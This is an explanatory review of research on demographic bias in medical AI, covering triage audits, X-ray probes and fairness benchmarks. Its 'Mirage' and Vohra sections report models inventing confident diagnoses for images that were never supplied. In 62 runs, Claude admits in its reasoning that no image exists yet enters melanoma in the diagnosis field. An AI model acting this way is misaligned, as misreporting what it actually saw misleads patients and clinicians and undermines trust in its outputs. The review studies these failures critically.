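At age 25, Claude sent 29 of 30 men to the emergency room and 2 of 30 women, a gap that random variation cannot explain. Yet the models rated the symptoms about equally severe in every version.

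Wong calls the cause diagnostic substitution. For young women, the models tended to settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a buildup of pressure around the brain that is five to nine times as common in women and mainly affects those of childbearing age. They then recommended a doctor's appointment, the usual route for treating it. For men, they more often raised the possibility of a tumor or other mass, which calls for an urgent scan. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass for 10 of 30 men aged 25 and no women of that age. There was no gap at 65, when the disorder is much less common, which also fits this explanation.

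The diagnosis probably contributes to the gap, but it doesn't determine the referral on its own. Gemini mentioned a mass for 26 of 30 women aged 25 but referred none of them to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed the disorder in 26 of 30 women aged 38 but referred all 30. A researcher could test the diagnosis's role by giving the model the diagnosis and then swapping the patient's gender. If the gap remained, gender would be affecting the referral through something other than the diagnosis.

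Thirty runs give precise results for this patient but no evidence about other symptoms. No clinician judged which referrals were right, although Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent attention in either sex because the disorder can permanently damage eyesight. The models could choose only among the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and many answers recommending an appointment for women said it should be prompt. The true difference in advice may therefore be smaller than the difference in the table.

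### Why the results conflict

Some findings that seem to conflict are compatible. The test of ChatGPT Health found no significant effect of race, while the study of 500 emergency cases found a small one, but the ChatGPT Health test could not have detected an effect that small.

The choice of task probably explains much of the rest. The largest effects appear where an identity is associated with a particular condition or service, such as intracranial hypertension in young women or mental-health care for homeless people. A question about how much pain someone is in has no such condition or service as a possible answer, and the pain audits found little effect. This would also explain why Vohra saw such large differences when the model had to name a disease with no other information. But these studies also differ in many other ways, and no experiment has yet varied the task while keeping the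 models and cases the same.

Results also depend on how a study indicates the patient's identity. The emergency study compared patients from each group with patients who had no stated identity, so the differences it found combine the effect of the specific group with the effect of mentioning any group at all. The test of ChatGPT Health had the same problem with race, which it stated only for Black patients. The pain audit avoided this problem by stating every patient's identity. Its results for names show that two cues for the same group can produce different answers.

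Studies also measure different things. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a model's accuracy, the stability of its answers when a prompt mentions race or sex, and the presence of stereotypes in its explanations are separate properties. If the patient in Wong's headache case had intracranial hypertension, a model could name it for both sexes but send only the men to the emergency room. A study of accuracy, like the one in radiology, would then find no bias.

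Results also differ between models, and not simply according to how new the model is. GPT-4 showed no differences in its opioid recommendations, but three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all treated young men and women differently in the headache case. A null result for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about other models or tasks.

It is unclear how far the text-only results carry over to cases with images. A clear image might reduce the effect of the patient's stated identity, or the model might largely ignore the image and respond to the text as before. Horiuchi and colleagues think the model largely ignores the image, because they found more significant differences with images than with written descriptions, but those counts are too close to chance to settle the question. Researchers can test this more directly by changing or removing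 the image.

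## Experiments that remove the image or change the person pictured

### How much the answer depends on the image

To test how much models use the image, Lotfinia and colleagues kept the question the same and replaced each chest X-ray with another patient's. Each question asked about a particular finding, and the new X-ray had either the same status as the original (finding present or absent) or the opposite one. A perfect model would keep all its correct answers when the status stayed the same and change all of them when it reversed. MedGemma 1.5 changed 24% of its correct answers when the status stayed the same and 54% when it reversed. Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model, changed 14% and 15%, so its answers barely depended on whether the finding was present.

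These swaps also replaced the person pictured, but they can't measure demographic bias because the new patient might have had a milder case or an X-ray taken from a different angle. Either difference could explain why MedGemma changed 24% of its answers.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used a program to paint over only the lesion in 219 images, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans. As a control, the program left the lesion alone and painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere, in case the models reacted to traces of editing. Nine commercial models correctly reported 83% to 89% of the lesions in the original images and still reported 41% to 62% of them after the erasure. On a separate set of images, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported between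 32% and 42% of the erased lesions.

Some erasures left signs of disease behind, and specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they checked. Even on those 20, the nine models reported the erased finding 43% of the time. None of them reported a lesion on a plain grey image. A model can therefore pass the grey-image test and still rely on the question or the surrounding anatomy when it receives a plausible picture.

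Misleading text can also outweigh an image. Gurram and colleagues cite an experiment by Buckley and colleagues (2026) in which a misleading case history sharply lowered one model's accuracy on published image challenges. A patient's stated identity might mislead a model in the same way, but none of these experiments varied that identity.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 questions about images they had not attached. They counted a response as a "mirage" if the model described the missing image without expressing doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models did this more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

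The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases far more often, including emergencies such as heart attacks. If an upload fails, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis even though the model received no image.

Across six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when they received no images. These figures overstate how much the models can do without images, because they include lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 66% with images and 44% without, so it kept two-thirds of its score. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5.1 kept only about half of its margin over that.

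Gu (2025) removed the images from 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that had been chosen because they need an image, and most models still scored above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored below 20% because it refused to answer, which is the better behavior for a medical system.

### Vohra's experiment

Vohra adapted the mirage test to check whether the invented diagnoses depend on the patient's identity. Each prompt stated that one image was attached, although none was, and asked for a diagnosis of "my chest X ray", "my brain MRI" or "my skin mole". Twelve versions of each prompt described the speaker as a man or woman, aged 32 or 65, and white, Black or brown, and a thirteenth gave no identity. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version 100 times for each image type, for a total of 11,700 answers. Each answer had separate fields for the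 diagnosis, which the model could leave empty, and the reasoning.

GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 12 identities and all three image types. The table gives its most frequent diagnosis for each and how many of 100 runs produced it.

| Stated identity | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pneumonia, 7 | Meningioma, 1 | Benign mole, 16 |
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax, 54 | Multiple sclerosis, 70 | Benign mole, 47 |
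| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53 | Multiple sclerosis, 72 | Benign mole, 42 |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77 | Neurosarcoidosis, 34 | Benign mole, 43 |
| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77 | Multiple sclerosis, 32 | Benign mole, 50 |
| Brown man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 31 | Neurocysticercosis, 25 | Benign mole, 52 |
| Brown woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 30 | Multiple sclerosis, 22 | Benign mole, 49 |
| White man, 65 | COPD, 41 | Glioma, 63 | Melanoma, 40 |
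| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43 | Meningioma, 58 | Melanoma, 30 |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34 | Meningioma, 38 | Seborrheic keratosis, 58 |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34 | Meningioma, 61 | Seborrheic keratosis, 47 |
| Brown man, 65 | Pulmonary edema, 18 | Glioma, 21 | Seborrheic keratosis, 45 |
| Brown woman, 65 | Pulmonary edema, 19 | Meningioma, 43 | Seborrheic keratosis, 62 |

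Race explained only part of the pattern in the diagnoses. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis most often for young Black patients, but sarcoidosis was also its most frequent answer for young white women. For older patients with a mole, its most frequent answer was melanoma if they were white and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, if they were Black or brown, a difference that could be dangerous.

Claude usually declined to give a diagnosis, with a few exceptions. Among 65-year-olds, it named melanoma in 94 of 100 runs for the white man, 5 for the white woman, and none for the Black man or woman. On chest X-rays, it named sarcoidosis in 43 runs for the young Black man and 13 for the young Black woman, and it declined every time for the other ten identities. Gemini gave a diagnosis in at most 3 of 100 runs for any identity.

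Vohra measured the effect of each identity with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of answers. If someone tosses a coin to choose one of the sets and shows you a random answer from it, the divergence is how much you learn, on average, about which set they chose. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

Claude's answers about the mole make a simple example. Without an identity, it declined in all 100 runs. For the older white man, it named melanoma in 94 and declined in 6. Pooling the two sets gives 47% melanoma and 53% refusals. The entropy of a set, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how varied its answers are. It is 0.997 for the pooled answers, 0 for the neutral set and 0.327 for the white man's. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus the average of the other two:

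0.997 − ½(0 + 0.327) ≈ 0.83

This was the highest value in the experiment. GPT-5.4's highest was 0.59, for the chest X-rays of the young Black man and woman, and Gemini's highest was 0.045.

These scores don't measure bias between groups directly, because they compare each identity with no identity. They also combine changes in the diagnosis with changes in how often the model gives one, and Claude's 0.83 comes entirely from changes in how often it gives one. To measure bias, it is more useful to compare the counts for two identities, such as melanoma in 94 runs for the white man and 5 for the white woman.

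In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. Some of these entries were tentative, such as "concerning for melanoma, pending dermoscopy". All 100 forms stated that an image was present. Hospital software that read only the form's fields could therefore pass on a melanoma diagnosis without a warning. A researcher who read only the reasoning would count the same answer as a refusal.

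When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion" in the prompt, Claude declined in all 100 runs, but GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed. It named seborrheic keratosis for the older brown woman in 62 runs with "mole" and 65 with "lesion". In another check, three rewordings of Claude's melanoma prompt produced divergences of at most 0.079, about a tenth of the effect of identity. But those rewordings evidently didn't include the change to "lesion", so the check underestimates how sensitive Claude is to wording.

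The experiment shows that a few words about the patient can determine both whether a model gives a diagnosis and which disease it names. An accurate prior could explain the direction of some differences, but hardly their size. The experiment doesn't establish whether the effect would persist with a clear image. The prompt also falsely claimed that there was an attachment, which may have encouraged invented answers, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in a hospital.

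### Judging health from a face

A photograph can reveal a person's apparent race, sex and age even when the text doesn't mention them. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 real photographs of adults' faces and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. For seven of the eight multiple-choice healthcare questions, the right answer is "cannot tell". These questions ask, for example, whether the person is sick, in pain or in urgent need of care, and whether they are a doctor or a nurse. The eighth describes the person as a qualified doctor and asks whether to trust their advice, and the right answer is yes.

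On these questions, Ovis2.5 was right 98.5% of the time, GPT-5.2 78%, LLaVA-1.6 12% and Llama 3.2 Vision 4%. A model would get LLaVA's score by answering only the question about the qualified doctor correctly. Llama scored lower, so it must have given a wrong or unusable answer even to that question for most of the photographs. Requiring "cannot tell" is a little strict, since a doctor would take a grimace as some evidence of pain, but that can't explain scores this low.

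The differences between groups are harder to interpret. Khazaie and colleagues report that InternVL3 gave adverse answers, such as "sick", nine times as often for Black faces as for Asian faces (0.9% versus 0.1%). Six questions about 171 Asian faces produce 1,026 answers, so 0.1% is a single answer, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio.

Llama had a much larger gap, with adverse answers in 58% of cases for men and 46% for women. It is debatable which group this harms, because four of the six possible adverse answers describe someone as ill, in pain or in need of prompt care. If a model used in an emergency department gave those answers less often for women, women could wait longer.

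Khazaie and colleagues chose real photographs to avoid the distortions of image generators. The disadvantage, as in audits of real scans, is that the images differ in other ways, such as expression, lighting and clothing.

### Which faces match medical jobs

Other audits look for stereotypes about health workers instead of patients. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose dual encoders from the CLIP and OpenCLIP families in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*. For each of 33 jobs, they gave the models a prompt such as "Photo of a dentist" and collected the 100 best-matching faces from FairFace, a dataset designed to balance racial groups.

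| Job | Average share of men among the 100 faces | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4% | 1–10% |
| Hospital receptionist | 10% | 0–28% |
| Gynecologist or obstetrician | 42% | 24–67% |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 13–81% |
| Paramedic | 76% | 73–79% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% | 88–95% |

The models agreed closely on nurses and ambulance drivers. The average for dermatologists looks balanced only because two models chose mostly men and two chose mostly women.

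The evidence on race is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Indian faces made up 33% of the matches for surgeons, compared with the 14% expected if all seven racial groups had equal shares. But in one OpenCLIP model, Indian faces were the largest group for 28 of the 33 jobs. That model might favor Indian faces for many kinds of prompt, and the researchers didn't try a neutral one such as "photo of a person". Their measure of age bias is also doubtful, because it treats equal shares of three age groups as ideal, which would mean a third of surgeons being under 20.

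Choosing only the 100 best matches also exaggerates small differences. If women's faces match "nurse" only slightly better on average, they can still take nearly all the top places. The results are relevant to software that ranks people or pictures, such as a hiring tool or an image search, but they are less informative about diagnosis. CheXzero started from CLIP's weights, but this study can't show whether such associations remained after its later training on X-rays.

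### Altering one attribute of the same image

A synthetic counterfactual image, the visual equivalent of an identity swap, is a real image edited to show how the same scan or face might look if one attribute were different. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a general test of social bias, instead generated a new person for each identity, using prompts that combined an identity with an activity. This is not enough to isolate the effect of identity, because two people generated this way can also differ in pose, clothing and background.

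*AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest medical equivalent of an identity swap, which alters the race that chest X-rays appear to show. A program turns an X-ray into a compact set of numbers and adjusts them to remove information about the patient's recorded race. A generator then redraws the X-ray using the label "Asian", "Black" or "white", and the researchers test whether a diagnostic model's predictions change between versions.

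The researchers tested the method on 100 image classifiers for each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It flagged about 96% of the strongly biased classifiers and 15% of the least biased ones. Not all of the 15% were false alarms, because the "least biased" category includes classifiers whose predictions depend on race in up to a fifth of cases. The method needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could also use it on vision-language models.

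The high detection rate may partly result from how the test was checked. Nobody can know how a real patient's X-ray would look if the patient were of another race, so Ma and colleagues estimated each classifier's true bias from the same learned representation that their generator uses. On artificial data, where they could calculate the true bias, the test again flagged 96% of biased models, but it also flagged 22% of those with little or no bias.

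The main threat to any such experiment is that the generator may change more than the intended attribute. Ma and colleagues assume that race is independent of everything else that shapes the image, but in MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are younger on average than white patients and more often women. A generator trained on these images could learn to make an X-ray look younger and more female when it changes the patient's race to Black. A classifier that responded only to age would then appear to respond to race.

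Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, provide some evidence of how large such side effects can be. Their generator, RadCF, can change a patient's apparent sex or age, the direction of the X-ray beam, or the presence of fluid around the lungs. They use separate classifiers to test whether an edit changed the intended attribute and left the others the same. They also test whether reversing the edit restores the original image.

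After an edit meant to change only the direction of the X-ray beam, the classifiers recognized the new direction in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 95%. They agreed with the original record of fluid around the lungs in only 73%, and the figure for three other generators was between 71% and 76%. Classifiers also make mistakes on real X-rays, so the edit didn't necessarily alter the disease in every image where they disagreed with the record. But if an edit to the patient's sex also removed the fluid, a model that correctly detected its absence would appear to be biased by sex.

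With synthetic photographs, too, it can be hard to tell a model's bias from a flaw in the images. In tests on *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of synthetic faces with and without expressions of pain, an existing pain detector did considerably worse on older faces than on those of young adults. The detector may be biased, or the image generator may have shown pain less clearly on older faces. Skin tone is especially hard to edit because it affects the whole picture. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) argues that generators would struggle to change so many pixels and then restore the original.

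As a precaution, Ma and colleagues compare two generated images instead of a generated image and a real one. Like the control edits in the lesion experiment, this accounts for the effects of editing in general, but it can't remove changes that come with the new race or sex. Radiologists could check whether the signs of disease have survived, but people can't recognize race from an X-ray, so researchers have to rely on another classifier to check whether the race edit worked. That classifier may have learned the same misleading associations as the generator.

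## What the models' internal representations reveal about patients

Researchers can examine the vectors that a model computes from an X-ray. If those vectors reveal the patient's race, the model might be using race to diagnose. This approach avoids editing the X-ray to show a different sex or race, which nobody can yet do without risking other changes to the image.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a finished model. They first freeze the model so that its weights cannot change, then run it on X-rays of patients whose sex is on record. Each X-ray produces a vector z. Next they fit a logistic regression, which gives every number in the vector a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and turns the total into a probability:

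p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Finally, they test the probe on other patients. No patient's images can be in both the training and test sets, or the probe could succeed by recognizing individuals. An AUC near 1 means that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to tell the sexes apart.

Much of the interest in probes comes from the discovery that neural networks can predict a patient's race from medical scans. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe cannot be seen in a scan. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The obvious explanations did not account for these results, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease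 and body build together gave about 0.65. One-ninth of a chest X-ray was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

A network trained to identify race may use signals that a diagnostic model does not, so Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) also tested a diagnostic model in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study. They froze a network they had trained to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR and replaced only its last layer, using one that predicts race. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the same kind of network trained on race from the start.

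Race may be easier to predict from some kinds of scan than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, and poorly at other institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on known differences between the racial groups in the data.

### Probes of vision-language models

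Yang and colleagues compared a probe of CheXzero with three radiologists at identifying patients' sex, age and race from the same 480 MIMIC-CXR images, balanced across all three attributes. The probe's AUC was 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

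Yang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes demographic information beyond human levels, but their comparison favors the probe. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the radiologists deliberately received no training for the task. A fairer comparison would use text prompts such as "The patient's race is Black", which require no training on labelled examples. With these prompts, CheXzero's AUCs were lower than the probe's but still mostly above chance. The reported confidence interval for Black patients, 0.77 to 0.78, is also too narrow. With 120 Black patients among the 480, it should be about 0.73 to 0.83.

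Sourget and colleagues tested six dual encoders with a linear probe, a k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The k-NN labels a patient according to the patients with the most similar vectors. The MLP is a small neural network that can use combinations of numbers that the linear probe's weighted sum can't capture. The table gives the AUCs for sex and race.

| Model | Sex, linear | Sex, MLP | Race, linear | Race, k-NN | Race, MLP |
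|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Whether a model "encodes race" depends heavily on the probe. The k-NN probe predicts race at close to chance for five of the six models, but the MLP predicts it moderately well for all six. Even the same kind of probe can produce different results in different studies. Sourget and colleagues' linear probe predicted sex from CheXzero's vectors with an AUC of 0.75, while Yang and colleagues' reached 0.92. The two teams may have taken vectors from different layers or trained their probes on different numbers of images.

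How strongly a model encodes patients' demographics also has little relation to how well it diagnoses them. CXR-CLIP's diagnoses were barely better than chance in the same study, yet its vectors are among the most predictive of sex and race.

Sourget and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most. The plots showed no visible separation by sex, race or age. The differences between groups were small and spread over many dimensions, so the probes could detect them even though the plots didn't show them. Suppose men and women differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in each of 100 unrelated dimensions. A classifier using two of those dimensions would have an AUC of only 0.58, and a plot of the two would look like a single cloud, but a classifier using all 100 would have an AUC of 0.92.

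Models can learn to encode patients' sex and race from images alone, without radiologists' reports. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) compares BiomedCLIP, a medical dual encoder, with two encoders trained only on images. On CheXpert, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.89 for BiomedCLIP, 0.98 for DINOv2, which learned mostly from everyday photographs, and 1.00 for RAD-DINO, which learned from X-rays. For race, the AUCs were 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78, in the same order.

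### From encoding to bias

Yang and colleagues suggest that demographic encoding might drive CheXzero's missed diagnoses. That inference requires four claims to be true:

1. X-rays contain information about a patient's sex, age and race.
2. The model's vectors retain that information.
3. The model's diagnoses depend on it.
4. This dependence causes more missed disease in some patient groups.

Probes provide evidence that X-rays and a model's vectors contain demographic information, but they do not test whether diagnoses depend on it. Suppose each of a model's vectors has two numbers. The first measures signs of fluid around the lungs, and the second is +1 for women and −1 for men. If the disease score is the first number, sex has no effect on the diagnosis. If the score is the first number minus 0.2 times the second, a woman scores 0.4 lower than a man with the same signs. A probe for sex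 would have an AUC of 1 in both cases, because both use the same vectors.

For a dual encoder, it is possible to say exactly where the dependence would have to be. CheXzero compares the image vector z with the vectors of two prompts, t₊ ("pneumonia") and t₋ ("no pneumonia"). With a scaling factor of 100, the log-odds of pneumonia are

100 × z·(t₊ − t₋)

The diagnosis therefore depends on the image vector only along the direction from one prompt's vector to the other's. If ill women and ill men have the same distribution along that direction, the model will miss the same share of both, even if their sex is clear from other directions. An MLP's success at predicting race from image vectors is weak evidence about such a model's diagnoses, because they depend only on a weighted sum of the vector's entries. That success is more relevant to generative models, in which a language model processes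 the image vectors further and could use more complicated patterns.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, by Glocker and colleagues, gives the best experimental evidence that probes are not enough. They trained the same probe for race on four networks, using CheXpert images.

| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
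| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had seen no X-rays in training, so it could not have learned to diagnose by race, but a probe could predict race from its vectors as well as from those of the disease models. Even a network with random weights preserved some information about race. CheXzero's AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients is therefore about what an encoder with no medical training might produce. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

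They also found that the models could encode race without a corresponding gap in error rates. When they resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease prevalence, the racial differences in error rates for "no finding" largely disappeared. For fluid around the lungs, the models still performed differently on Black patients, and their disease scores were slightly shifted. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they caution that visual inspection of the vectors could miss a weak effect.

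Proof that a model's predictions depend on a patient's age would not settle whether the model is biased. The model might be using accurate information about how common a disease is at each age, which can improve its predicted probabilities while making its error rates less equal across age groups.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

One way to test use is to remove the information and measure the diagnosis again. In the simplest version, researchers find the direction u in which the vectors differ by sex and subtract each vector's component along it:

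z′ = z − (z·u)u

If a model relies on sex to make diagnoses, removing the direction that encodes sex in its internal representations should change those diagnoses. But removing a direction can also remove evidence of disease. For example, if ageing and an eye disease both thin the same tissue, removing the age direction also removes some evidence of the disease, and accuracy falls even though the model never used age as a shortcut.

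*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of medical image encoders, including some for eye scans, cautions that a model's disease scores alone can show that it depends on demographics, but not the source of that dependence. The amount of demographic information in a model did not predict how much its diagnoses relied on it. On one set of eye images, DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than RETFound, an encoder trained on eye scans, but DINOv2's diagnostic performance fell the most after age information was erased. On another set, DINOv2's performance fell the least.

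Erasure can also be incomplete. Linear probes for sex and for age over 60 dropped to chance after erasure, which is the usual standard of success, but an MLP could still predict age from every model's vectors, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.80. A dual encoder could not use this remaining information in zero-shot diagnosis, which depends on a weighted sum of the vector's entries, but a generative model might.

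In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of one layer at a time in general-purpose models and measured how much this changed the effect of a gender cue. These measurements poorly predicted where an intervention would reduce bias (r = 0.33). Intervening on the layer where replacement had the second-largest effect barely changed the bias.

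The chest-drain test instead varies the suspected shortcut in the images. Sourget and colleagues built two test sets from the NIH collection, one in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and one in which none did. They measured performance with an adjusted score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Five models did better on the set with drains, by between 0.09 and 0.30. This is much better evidence that the models use drains than a probe that detects drains would be, because the test measures the diagnosis itself. It still isn't conclusive, since patients with drains may have had collapsed lungs that were easier to see for other reasons.

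A similar test for sex would compare a model's performance on two sets of images, one in which most of the ill patients are men and one in which most are women. Researchers would have to match the patients for age and disease severity, which few datasets allow.

### Demographic shortcuts at a new hospital

A shortcut that works at one hospital may fail at another with different patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 image-only classifiers on MIMIC-CXR for four diagnoses, using several training methods. They probed each model for demographic information, then tested the models on images from five other collections.

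Within MIMIC-CXR, models that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models use demographic shortcuts. The p-values suggest that each correlation was calculated from only about 25 to 35 models. Another factor, such as training time, could increase both the encoding and the gap. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a counterexample on CheXpert, where models detecting atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) had small fairness gaps even though their vectors strongly encoded patients' demographics.

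Models that were more accurate on MIMIC-CXR were generally more accurate on images from other hospitals too, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, the models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps on the other hospitals' images. Separately, a model trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap on that dataset, but on MIMIC-CXR its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

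Yang, Zhang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. On average across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Training methods that remove group information also did well. The size of the advantage is less certain than it appears, because the p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, again seem to come from comparing bootstrap samples, and the 42 combinations reuse many of the same models and patients.

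This is a good practical reason to measure encoding, even though a probe cannot show that a particular model is biased. This study did not test vision-language models, so it is uncertain whether the advice applies to them. But reliance on local shortcuts could also be why CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier only on MIMIC-CXR.

### Explaining a diagnosis in words

Some explanation methods promise to reveal a bias without any demographic labels. Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025), in *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, tested one that describes a classifier as a weighted list of words. It first trains a logistic regression on a dual encoder's image vectors, in this case to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays. It then approximates the regression's weights β by a sum of word vectors:

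β ≈ c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …

A large positive weight for "globular" would mean that the classifier associates a globular shape with an enlarged heart. If the classifier also associated being male with an enlarged heart, "male" should get a positive weight too.

The researchers built biases into the training data to see whether the method would find them. When they changed the brightness of images in one class, the weights for "bright" or "dark" shifted in both CLIP and UniMedCLIP, a medical version. Blurring the images increased the weight of "blurred" in CLIP but had little effect in UniMedCLIP. They then made men increasingly common among the ill patients and women among the healthy ones, in steps up to 25%. The weight for "male" should have risen, but neither model showed a consistent trend, and "female" received a higher weight than "male".

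Bertolini and colleagues think the method failed because the models represent sex differently in words and in images. Both models' image vectors were generally more similar to the vector for "male" than to the one for "female", whatever the patient's sex. A probe can find a direction that separates women's X-rays from men's even if the vector for "female" does not point along it. The classifiers may also have learned little from the imbalance, in which case there was no bias to find. Either way, the absence of sex-related words from the list is poor evidence that a medical model does not use sex.

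### Associations that reach the output

Studies of general-purpose models suggest that measuring what a model associates with a group is more informative than testing whether its vectors reveal a person's group. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured which groups a model associates with pleasant or unpleasant words. For each photograph of a face, they compared the image vector's similarity to 25 positive words with its similarity to 25 negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching words for the same face and averaged how positive those words were. Across 114 similar analyses, covering BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP, the association in the vectors and the bias in the retrieved items had an average rank correlation of 0.83.

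The correlation is high partly because both measurements use the same similarities between images and words. The researchers acknowledge that the link might seem obvious, but point out that its strength varied considerably between groups. They also say that their design does not fully establish causation.

Zero-shot diagnosis works much like this retrieval task. The closest medical equivalent would compare X-rays of equally ill women and men, and measure whether the women's are less similar to "pneumonia", relative to "no pneumonia". This could detect a shift in the diagnosis itself, which a probe for sex cannot do.

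The link between bias in the vectors and bias in the output may be weaker in models that are trained further for a task. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier studies of such models in which the link was weak or inconsistent. Generative medical models are probably more like these models, because their language models learn new ways to use the image vectors after the image encoder has been trained.

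## Benchmarks and fairness scores

A benchmark gives every model the same images, questions and scoring rules so that researchers can compare the results. A fairness benchmark also needs a record of each patient's group, which many medical datasets lack. *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 public image collections for fairness research, including its own, and only four record race.

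Building a fairness benchmark means choosing the images, the patient attributes, the task and the score. Even an attribute that seems easy to record, such as skin tone, can be unreliable. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, so two photographs of the same patient could be assigned to different groups.

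### Harvard-FairVLMed

Harvard-FairVLMed is the most widely used fairness benchmark for medical vision-language models. Luo and colleagues built it from the records of 10,000 patients who received care for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, at Massachusetts Eye and Ear between 2015 and 2022. For each patient, it includes one scan of the back of the eye, one ophthalmologist's note, and six attributes: age, gender, race, ethnicity, preferred language and marital status.

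The notes average 147 words, but CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so GPT-4 shortened them. GPT-4 was told to give the key details, including whether the patient had glaucoma, in 180 characters.

The diagnoses come from a test of each patient's field of vision rather than from the notes, which avoids the main weakness of the chest X-ray labels. A patient counts as having glaucoma if the average loss of sensitivity is more than 3 decibels and two other measures are abnormal, and as healthy if the loss is no more than 1 decibel and the other measures are normal. Patients in between fit neither definition, so the benchmark leaves out many borderline cases, and models would probably do worse in a clinic.

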